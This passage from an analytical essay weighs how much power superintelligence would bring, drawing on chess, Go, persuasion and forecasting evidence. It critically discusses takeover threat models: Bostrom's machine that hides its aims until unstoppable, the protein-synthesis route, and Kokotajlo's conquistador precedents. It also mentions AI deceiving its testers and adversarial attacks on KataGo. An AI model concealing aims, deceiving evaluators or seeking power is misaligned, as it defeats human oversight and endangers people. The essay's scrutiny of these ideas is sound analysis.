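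Chomsky and his critics draw different lessons from the history of physics. Newton thought it absurd that one body could pull on another across empty space. Chomsky infers that science never made the world intelligible and instead lowered its aim to finding intelligible theories. Boudry and his co-authors stress how people have adapted. Experienced physicists, for example, acquire a feel for curved space and often know roughly what answer to expect before they calculate it. The disagreement is partly about whether getting used to an idea counts as understanding it. For most practical purposes it does, since a physicist with a good feel for a theory can spot errors and extend the theory to new cases.

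Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors might have concluded that humans, having evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space-time. They would have been wrong, even though human brains have hardly changed since. Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who declares a mystery permanent must show that no possible combination of instruments, mathematics and collaboration would help. They expect research to get slower and more expensive, but never to reach an absolute limit.

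McGinn would therefore have to know a good deal about consciousness to be sure that we can never explain it. But the history of science is a biased sample, because it records only the concepts that people did acquire. A participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* makes a similar point against universality, that we could not tell if we had missed an idea no human can think of. Chomsky's biological argument makes some limit likely but does not show where it is, and the successes of science make it unlikely that the limit is close to what we know now. Neither side can say whether a superintelligence would get past that limit.

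### Limits that bind every mind

Some limits apply to a superintelligence as much as to people. If it is a program, for instance, it cannot solve Turing's halting problem. Deutsch told Patel that physicists could understand a law of physics even if it contained a function nobody can compute. They would write the function as f(x) and study its properties, though they would lose some ability to predict.

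Turing's result rules out only a method that works for every program, so one mind could still settle more cases than another. Individual cases may still be solvable with effort. In 2024 an online collaboration proved which five-state Turing machines ever stop when started on a blank tape. Nobody has done this for machines with six states. A superintelligence might settle more cases than we have, but it too would eventually reach cases it couldn't settle.

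Other problems have answers that any mind could compute if it had enough time, but the time needed grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through n cities. There are (n − 1)!/2 possible routes, where (n − 1)! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. Ten cities give 181,440 routes. A computer that checked a billion billion routes a second would take about 140,000 years to check every route for thirty cities, and more than twenty billion times the age of the universe for forty.

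When the work needed to solve a problem doubles with each extra city or other unit, speed helps very little. Even an emulation running a million times faster than us could handle only about twenty more units in the same time if it used the same method, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

A cleverer method can help far more. In 2006, mathematicians found a tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest, without checking every route. Most computer scientists believe that no method is fast on every instance of this problem, but nobody has proved it. People also rarely need the best answer, and good approximations often take little computation. Exponential growth therefore limits intelligence much less than it limits brute force.

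Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. If a superintelligence produced a route shorter than a thousand kilometres, anyone could confirm its length by adding up the distances. Proving that no shorter route exists would usually be harder. People could therefore rely on some of a superintelligence's results without understanding how it found them.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

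One experiment tested whether people can learn ideas from a machine that is already better than they are. It used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the program's neural network contains many human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the network for concepts that humans did not have.

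The researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines it had considered. The network represents every position as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for a second list, v, that scored the preferred line at least as high as the inferior one at every move. In symbols, v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line, z⁻ comes from the inferior one, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. They chose the qualifying list whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to make most entries zero, and treated it as a candidate concept.

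The researchers then filtered the candidates. A concept had to be *teachable*, meaning an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improved on unseen positions after training on examples of it. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. A concept also had to be *novel*, meaning the researchers could reconstruct it better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remainder, leaving under 2 percent of the original candidates.

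Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
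|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, before retreating it to the same square. The weakness later justified giving up the queen, which players value at nine points, for two pieces worth six in total. The grandmaster's score on puzzles about this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

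The gain is encouraging but uncertain. Schut and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, the eight rises, three ties and two falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement would still probably not be due to chance, but the evidence for it would be much weaker.

It is also unclear why the grandmasters improved. As the researchers acknowledge, the new puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. The researchers compared the weaker program they taught with one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. They call the result a proof of concept.

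Their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), went further and described AlphaZero's extra knowledge as something humans could ultimately understand. The experiment supports this for, at most, some of that knowledge. The researchers selected concepts that a weaker learner could pick up from a few examples, so they would probably have discarded any that humans could not understand. The high rejection rate is not evidence that such concepts exist, because many rejected candidates may have been familiar ideas or patterns that fitted only one position.

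The way the grandmasters learned also fits neither of Vlerick and Boudry's kinds of failure. Mathematicians can describe a tesseract exactly but can't picture it, whereas the grandmasters got better at finding the moves although nobody had put the concepts into words. Even the researchers found it hard to say what the examples of a single concept had in common. People may be able to learn some of a machine's skill by practice before anyone can explain it, at least in a game where the machine can supply as many worked examples as they have time to study.

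## What do machines that already outperform people show?

AlphaZero can teach grandmasters something about chess, but programs of its kind beat them almost every time. Such contests are the most direct evidence of how much greater ability helps a machine win, and of what people can do to limit that advantage. None of these machines is a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, so each contest tests superiority at only one task.

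### Chess with a piece missing

A person has so little chance against a top chess program in an even game that the result hardly indicates how large the gap is. Odds games, in which the stronger side starts without one of its pieces, measure the gap better. The handicap at which both sides score equally shows how much material the stronger side's extra skill can replace. Even a knight is a large handicap, since a master who loses one to another master and gets nothing in return will usually resign.

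Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that, like AlphaZero, learned chess by playing against itself. Its developers have trained networks for odds games, and the grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs the resulting bots on his home computers. The table gives some of their results.

| Leela plays without | Opponents | Time for each player | Leela's wins | Draws | Leela's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
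| a knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| a knight | Awonder Liang, grandmaster | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| a rook | grandmasters in the world top 50 | mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 39 | 11 | 9 |
| a rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 18 | 8 | 5 |

Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) calls the win over Lenderman an important milestone. Liang won one and drew three of the four games he played outside the blitz section of his match. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) concludes from Liang's match that even strong players with an extra knight now have little hope at blitz speed and need longer games to stay competitive. A post in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*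 reports that Leela scored 8.5 points out of 9 against Fabiano Caruana, one of the highest-rated players in the world.

An extra rook helps less against the chess engine Leela than players expect. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players alive, lost 14–2 when Leela played without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Father, 2025) quotes a post by Kaufman saying that Nakamura was surprised the larger handicap made so little difference.

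The Jerusalem event was the strictest of these tests. Nineteen players met at a chess club in November 2025, with prize money for wins and draws and no opportunity to cheat. In most games, Leela started without a rook. The players thought for up to two hours at real boards, while Leela played up to twelve games at once at blitz speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) checked the rook games with another program that grades move accuracy. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97 percent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent. From these games, Kaufman estimates that in slow chess a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight.

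Those estimates show roughly how large a gap in skill extra material can offset. If Leela is about as strong as the best program of 2020, which was rated 3558 Elo, an extra knight makes up for a deficit of more than 900 points. Without the extra knight, the weaker player would score about one point in every 250 games.

In early 2026, Kaufman went further and offered $300 to the first strong player who could come out ahead over thirty blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight. With three minutes each and no added time, Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games. Kaufman then allowed an extra second a move. Of all the grandmasters and international masters who tried, only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 to 14. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) adds that beating the bot took more than seventy moves on average,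 because it aimed for blocked positions, where the human could not easily use the extra material. Kaufman is sure that Leela's results would get noticeably worse with every minute added to the clock.

These results are striking because Leela starts from objectively lost positions. An opponent who made no serious mistakes would win every game, and so would a person using a second chess program. Leela can make up for the missing material only through human errors. It keeps the position complicated until the opponent overlooks something, which is less likely when the opponent has more time to think. At rook odds, Leela performed about 600 points better at blitz than in the slow games in Jerusalem. Casual online games may also overstate the bots' strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a collection of statistics from such games, warns that these statistics are probably biased in Leela's favour.

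Odds chess is an imperfect model of a superintelligence that starts with few resources and wins anyway. The handicaps in chess are comparatively small. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth one point and a queen nine, a full army is worth 39 points, so a missing rook is about an eighth of it. A program on a few rented computers would be much further behind a state than that. But chess also offers little scope for deception and none for recruiting the opponent's pieces, so a clever player has fewer ways to catch up than it would have in the real world.

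### Simple tricks that beat superhuman Go programs

People have beaten a superhuman Go program without a handicap. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to attack KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker did not play Go well, but it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by exploiting a blind spot. Human experts could learn the trick and use it to beat KataGo and other top programs consistently, without a computer's help.

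In Go, players take turns placing stones, and they capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. To trick KataGo, the attacker lets it build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's own, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misjudges the danger to ring-shaped groups and does not rescue the ring in time. People can easily see the threat and explain to a novice how to counter it.

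Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three ways to close the hole.

- *Practice on the weak spot.* From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from ring positions. The program stopped losing to the original attacker. But when the researchers retrained the attacker, it won 56 percent of its games against the version of May 2024, even with KataGo searching 65,536 positions for every move. Another attacker found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo makes a pointless gift of two stones.
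- *An arms race.* The researchers trained attacker and defender against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers but lost 42 percent of its games to the last one at the same depth of search. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, won 81 percent at a shallower depth.
- *A different design.* They replaced the type of neural network that KataGo uses with another type, a vision transformer. The resulting program also fell for ring attacks.

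The last result rules out the explanation that the old type of network could not represent rings properly. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method instead. A program that learns only from games against itself never faces an opponent that plays differently, so it can learn a way of judging groups that works in those games but fails badly elsewhere.

The Go results are the best evidence that a machine can be far above people on average and still lose to a simple plan. They fit Chilson and Schwitzgebel's idea of strange intelligence. It is less clear how reassuring they are. The attackers learned by playing repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, and could look up how it would respond to any position. A company can practise this way on an AI system it owns, but the system's other opponents may not be able to. Attackers also tend to win less often as KataGo searches more deeply.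 The stakes are also low in Go, where a failed plan loses only a game.

### A prediction about persuasion and forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chess and Go might be special because quick calculation matters so much in them. They think few real-world tasks allow machines to "blow past human performance" as chess did. In many other tasks, the outcome depends so heavily on chance that even a perfect mind would make errors, and they believe trained people already do about as well as possible.

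Narayanan and Kapoor named two such tasks. One was forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, where they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams of people with simple automated tools. The other was persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They dismissed an earlier test, in which a chatbot tried to get people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, as weak evidence of danger because people often give to charity without any chatbot.

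*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest test of AI persuasion so far. Its four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, compared leading AI models with several groups of people. In the experiments on political attitudes, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 15 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told the participants whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

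| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for an average of eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. The AI still shifted opinion more than 1.5 times as much as they did. Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on which group the person came from.

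Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it tied with the coached debaters. Normally, it wrote 294 words in less than a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54.

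Their explanation is that a fast writer can put more factual claims into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups in the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were bad at telling which claims were false. The evidence is good but incomplete, because the restriction also changed the length and timing of the messages.

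In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to a long conversation with a stranger, and few voters would give a campaign that much attention.

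The result is consistent with the literal wording of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion. Changing one's mind about a policy isn't acting against one's self-interest, and they had said more than a year before this experiment appeared that small charitable gifts wouldn't count. The prediction is hard to test fairly, since researchers cannot ethically talk people into doing themselves serious harm. But the reason they gave for it now looks wrong, at least for persuasion in writing. If trained people were close to the limit of persuasive ability, no machine could have beaten champion debaters by this much. They had also argued that human slowness is irrelevant to most tasks, but here it seems to account for most of the machine's lead.

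Hackenburg and colleagues also disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and they acknowledge that people who can use prepared answers might do better. A canvasser with a good stock of ready-made replies is an example of what Narayanan and Kapoor meant by a person with simple tools.

Negotiation is a harder test than a policy discussion or a £1 donation, because the other party has something to lose and expects the other side to be self-interested. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators, salespeople and politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that rapport and standing may matter more face to face. A negotiator can also lose every argument and still turn down the deal. Better arguments may change what people believe they would get without a deal, but they don't by themselves make that outcome worse.

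### Forecasting against teams

Forecasting comes closer to testing the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, because researchers have compared AI systems with teams of trained people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly matches a team of ten professional forecasters against a team made up of its ten best bots. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the people won. According to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the bots scored as follows:

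| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last difference is negligible. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 94 percent of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot, though bots took four of the top ten places in summer, compared with only one in spring.

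Other comparisons look better for the machines. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. This is weaker evidence than the team match, because luck plays a large part in a single tournament and helps decide who wins in a crowded field. Even Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, described the bots' successes in recent cups as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

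In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them. It ranked above them on prediction-market questions, which often call for judgment about one-off events. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer forecasts.

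Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the people in that comparison worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a stake in the matter, but its objection is still strong because trials in an earlier research project found that teams consistently outperform individuals. The Metaculus match avoids much of the problem by using a current human team, which kept level with the machines.

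The forecasting prediction has not failed either, though it has come close, because machines have caught up with trained people but have not meaningfully passed them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about the two tasks as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". For forecasting, "soon-to-be falsified" is more defensible than "now-falsified". The bots went from a clear defeat to a near tie in about a year. Staying level with the professionals for several more seasons would suggest that both are near the limit of what anyone can predict, as Narayanan and Kapoor claimed, while a clear lead for the bots would show that people were not near that limit.

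In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander reports that AI systems equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. Experts he spoke to thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how a party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. To plan far ahead, a machine would need to answer questions like these, because planning requires guessing what would follow from each available action.

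### Brilliant at mathematics, slower at games

The unevenness is even more visible in tests of general-purpose models. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors and cut the set from 50 problems to 43, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain a rise of that size.

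The same model did much worse on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small game-like environments whose rules the player must work out by trial and error. People can solve all of them. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, used a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working context.

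The second score gives less reason to hope that machines will keep some exploitable weakness. Much of the apparent gap came from how the software handled the model's record of what it had already seen, which engineers could fix without a smarter model. Some weaknesses are harder to remove. The Go program KataGo still had its blind spot after well over a year of deliberate training against it.

### Which sense of "in kind" the contests support

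All of these systems run on ordinary computers, so none goes beyond computation. The persuasion experiments come closest to showing a gap in practical time. At the debaters' pace, a person would need more than eight minutes to write a reply as long as the AI's, which is too slow for a live conversation. But prepared text or several people typing at once could make up much of the difference, so the gap is far smaller than the one for the million-fold emulation.

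Machines that already outperform people show little sign of using ideas that humans cannot grasp. In Jerusalem, Leela won with complicated tactics that strong players can usually find given enough time. The mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems already knew the answers. In Go, even amateurs understand rings of stones, a concept that KataGo lacks.

Of the senses in which superintelligence might differ in kind from human ability, the best supported is that people could not resist it, as long as the terms of the contest stay fixed. A chess grandmaster has almost no chance against a top program when both sides start with the same pieces and the grandmaster has three minutes on the clock, but with an extra knight and ninety minutes, a strong grandmaster can expect roughly even results.

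## How much power does greater intelligence bring?

Real-world contests don't have fixed terms as chess does, and the sides may start with very different resources. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known account of how intelligence could still bring overwhelming power.

### From abilities to a decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers": improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, research on new technology, and making money. A machine with only the first could use it to acquire the others. In his scenario, the machine then hides its aims and gathers resources while people can still stop it, and acts openly once they can't.

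Bostrom repeats Yudkowsky's example to explain how a machine without a body might do this. The machine learns to design proteins, emails the designs to laboratories that make DNA to order, and pays or tricks somebody into mixing the contents of the vials that arrive. The proteins assemble into tiny devices, which build better ones. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sums up Bostrom's case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, and notes that a machine this good at planning would also avoid any attempt that people might detect and stop.

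None of these abilities brings power by itself, because each needs something from outside the machine.

| Ability | What it could bring | What it also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | a plan that opponents notice too late | information about what the opponents know and can do |
| Social manipulation | human allies | people who will listen and who control something useful |
| Hacking | computers, money and secrets | connected systems with flaws that nobody has fixed |
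| Technology research | new weapons | laboratories, materials and time for tests |

Some of these needs would be easy to meet, since billions of people are online and most software has flaws. Laboratories and tests are a bigger obstacle. The protein example assumes that designs nobody has built will work after very few attempts.

Superhuman abilities would also matter much less if a rival had them too. In Bostrom's view, whether anyone gets a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let them dominate the world, depends largely on how fast AI improves compared with the leader's head start. If the leader is *m* months ahead and ability doubles every *d* months, the leader is 2^(m/d) times as capable as its nearest rival. A six-month head start would make the leader 64 times as capable if ability doubles every month, but only 1.4 times as capable if it doubles every year.

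Even a large lead may not be decisive, and its holder may not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. Bostrom responds to this case by arguing that governments fear the losses a war would bring, have scruples and must keep their own side united, whereas a machine might have none of these constraints.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

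People who doubt Bostrom's scenario often ask how exactly a machine would defeat humanity. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer that they don't know and don't need to know. Someone playing against the chess program Stockfish can predict that it will win but not which moves it will make, because anyone who could predict its moves would play as well as it does. The book includes a story in which an AI wins, but Yudkowsky and Soares warn that real events would unfold differently.

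One objection is that this makes the claim untestable. If a critic finds a flaw in the story, Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a smarter player would have chosen another plan. They would be right that a flaw in one plan doesn't show that every plan would fail, but they could give the same reply even if no winning plan existed.

The chess prediction is much easier to test because Stockfish has a record of many thousands of games and both sides start with the same pieces. To predict the winner, one has to know how skilled each side is and whether the position leaves the better player a way to win. If Stockfish had only a king against a king and a queen, any club player could predict that it would lose, again without knowing the moves.

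There is no record of contests between superintelligences and humanity, and people disagree about what advantages each side would start with. Narrower contests provide some evidence, such as odds chess, where a stronger player can make up for starting without a knight or rook. Yudkowsky and Soares could make their claim easier to test by saying in advance how often a system with a certain level of skill should break into a well-defended network, and which results would make them less confident. A contest between a superintelligence and humanity would remain untestable, because people could not repeat it after losing.

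A definition of superintelligence can also hide the question of how much power intelligence brings. *The Problem* (2024), published by MIRI, the research institute where both writers work, defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. Such an AI would be powerful by definition, but evidence that machines can become much better thinkers than people would not be enough to show that it is possible, because military capacity also depends on factories, weapons and supplies.

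### Who gives the machine its power?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the debate should be about power rather than intelligence. Like the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, they attribute humanity's power to accumulated knowledge and tools rather than better brains. They call modern humans "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor break the usual story about AI into two steps. Greater capability gives machines more power, and greater power leads to people losing control. Researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly expect the first step to happen, so they try to give powerful machines the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they would rather prevent it from giving machines more power. For example, engineers can limit a program's access to what its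 job requires, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit.

They also expect organisations to hand important decisions to AI only slowly. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on a system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the benefits of modernising it are well known.

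Both examples concern machines that wait for permission. A machine that deceives its testers could behave well with the paperclips and badly in the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that defenders can inspect a system's internals and use other AIs to help. Using other AIs helps only if they are reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that no AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people working with AI also depends on that AI being reliable.

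Competition may also push organisations the other way. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will favour well-controlled AI because badly controlled AI makes too many errors. Yet they concede that a business in which a person approves every decision may lose to a less safe competitor. They also exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and needs a separate study. This is a serious gap, since armed forces exist to overcome resistance and are under great pressure not to fall behind. Their distinction does show that capability won't automatically become power, but it is much less certain that people will keep the two apart.

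### What thinking faster cannot speed up

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks how much more intelligence helps when something else is scarce. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so a biologist who thinks faster still has to wait for them. Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose among them. Laws and habits delay new medicines, some systems are too complex to predict, and nothing can break the laws of physics.

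Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, six of thinking and four of waiting for experiments. A machine that thought instantly would finish in four years, only 2.5 times as fast. To finish in one year, it would also have to cut the waiting by three quarters, perhaps by choosing better experiments or running several at once. Amodei expects powerful AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, roughly a tenfold acceleration. He must therefore expect AI to eliminate much of the waiting too, and he does say that, over time, intelligence makes it possible to overcome many obstacles.

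A tenfold acceleration would be extraordinary and a great advantage in an arms race, though it is far smaller than the millionfold difference in thinking speed that Bostrom imagines. Some of Amodei's limits also apply only to machines that accept them. For example, the need for legal approval delays a company selling a medicine, but it would not delay an AI that set out to build a weapon illegally. Amodei acknowledges that an AI with bad aims might ignore the limits that protect people.

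### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Planning requires prediction, and some things are very hard to predict at any level of intelligence. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base this argument on chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster's first measurement is off by ε, the error after a time *t* is about ε × e^(λt), where λ says how fast errors grow. The forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, so it lasts for

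T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / ε).

With a tolerance of 1, a λ of 1 per day and an initial error of 10⁻³, the forecast lasts ln(1,000) = 6.9 days. A superintelligence with instruments a million times more precise would start with an error of 10⁻⁹, and its forecast would last 20.7 days. The millionfold improvement only triples the forecast's length, and each further factor of ten adds 2.3 days. Similarly, detailed weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days, according to Heninger and Johnson.

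Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos also makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a machine to control someone precisely over a long period. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but nobody knows how much this affects the brain as a whole. They also point out that forecasters can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system when they can't predict its details. In the persuasion experiments, for example, AI shifted average opinion without anyone predicting how a given participant would respond. Similarly, a machine that needed a few hundred helpers could contact a million people and see who agreed, without having to predict each person's answer.

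The argument is also limited because a planner can choose what to rely on. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter says that a capable machine would make plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. *You can't predict a game of pinball* illustrates chaos with a ball whose path soon becomes impossible to predict. Players who want better scores try to avoid such situations, and a commenter there replies that control usually works this way.

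A planner can also correct errors as they appear. In the numerical example, a forecaster who starts with an error of 10⁻³ and measures again every day keeps the error to at most about 2.7 × 10⁻³. Similarly, a pilot flies through turbulence by correcting for gusts without predicting them. Frequent correction suits a machine that reacts much faster than people do.

Chaos therefore limits long secret plans more than it limits quick reactions. A machine preparing a surprise attack could not practise in the real world, and once the attack began it would have to deal with many governments responding simultaneously. If it waited until it was sure of success, people would have more time to discover the plan.

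### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

Tiny forces have sometimes defeated empires. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues that a small AI might do the same without godlike technology. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, had over 200,000 inhabitants and drew on an empire of several million. Two years later he had conquered it. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, kidnapped the emperor at their first meeting and ruled for a time by giving orders through him.

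Kokotajlo doubts that steel, horses and gunpowder alone explain the Spanish conquest of Mexico. He thinks that if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors and trained them, they would probably have failed to conquer the country. He suggests that the Spaniards also had more experience of conquest, and so were better at judging whom to befriend and which promises they could get away with breaking.

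Cortés had far more than 500 men by the final siege, with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Many of the allies, such as the people of Tlaxcala, had their own reasons for wanting to bring down the Aztecs. Their role makes the precedent less extreme but arguably more relevant to AI. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which a group with AI advisers defeats another group of people, and the advisers end up ruling. An AI would not need its own army if a large human faction thought it could use the AI against its enemies.

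Disease may explain even more of the Spanish victories than the alliances do. Smallpox reached Mexico during the war and killed huge numbers of people who had no immunity. An epidemic, probably also smallpox, killed the Inca emperor before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons then fought a civil war over the throne. When readers raised this, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos. He withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books.

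He had argued that an empire 90 percent smaller would still have vastly outnumbered the invaders. That is true, since a tenth of five million people is still a thousand times 500. But an epidemic that kills commanders, farmers and an emperor also leaves the survivors unable to organise or feed an army. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), attributes the Spanish success mainly to disease, divisions among the local peoples and steel weapons, and gives little credit to the conquerors' genius.

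In Kokotajlo's third case, Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513 without help from an epidemic. He usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. But he was attacking harbours from the sea, which is much easier than ruling the empires behind them.

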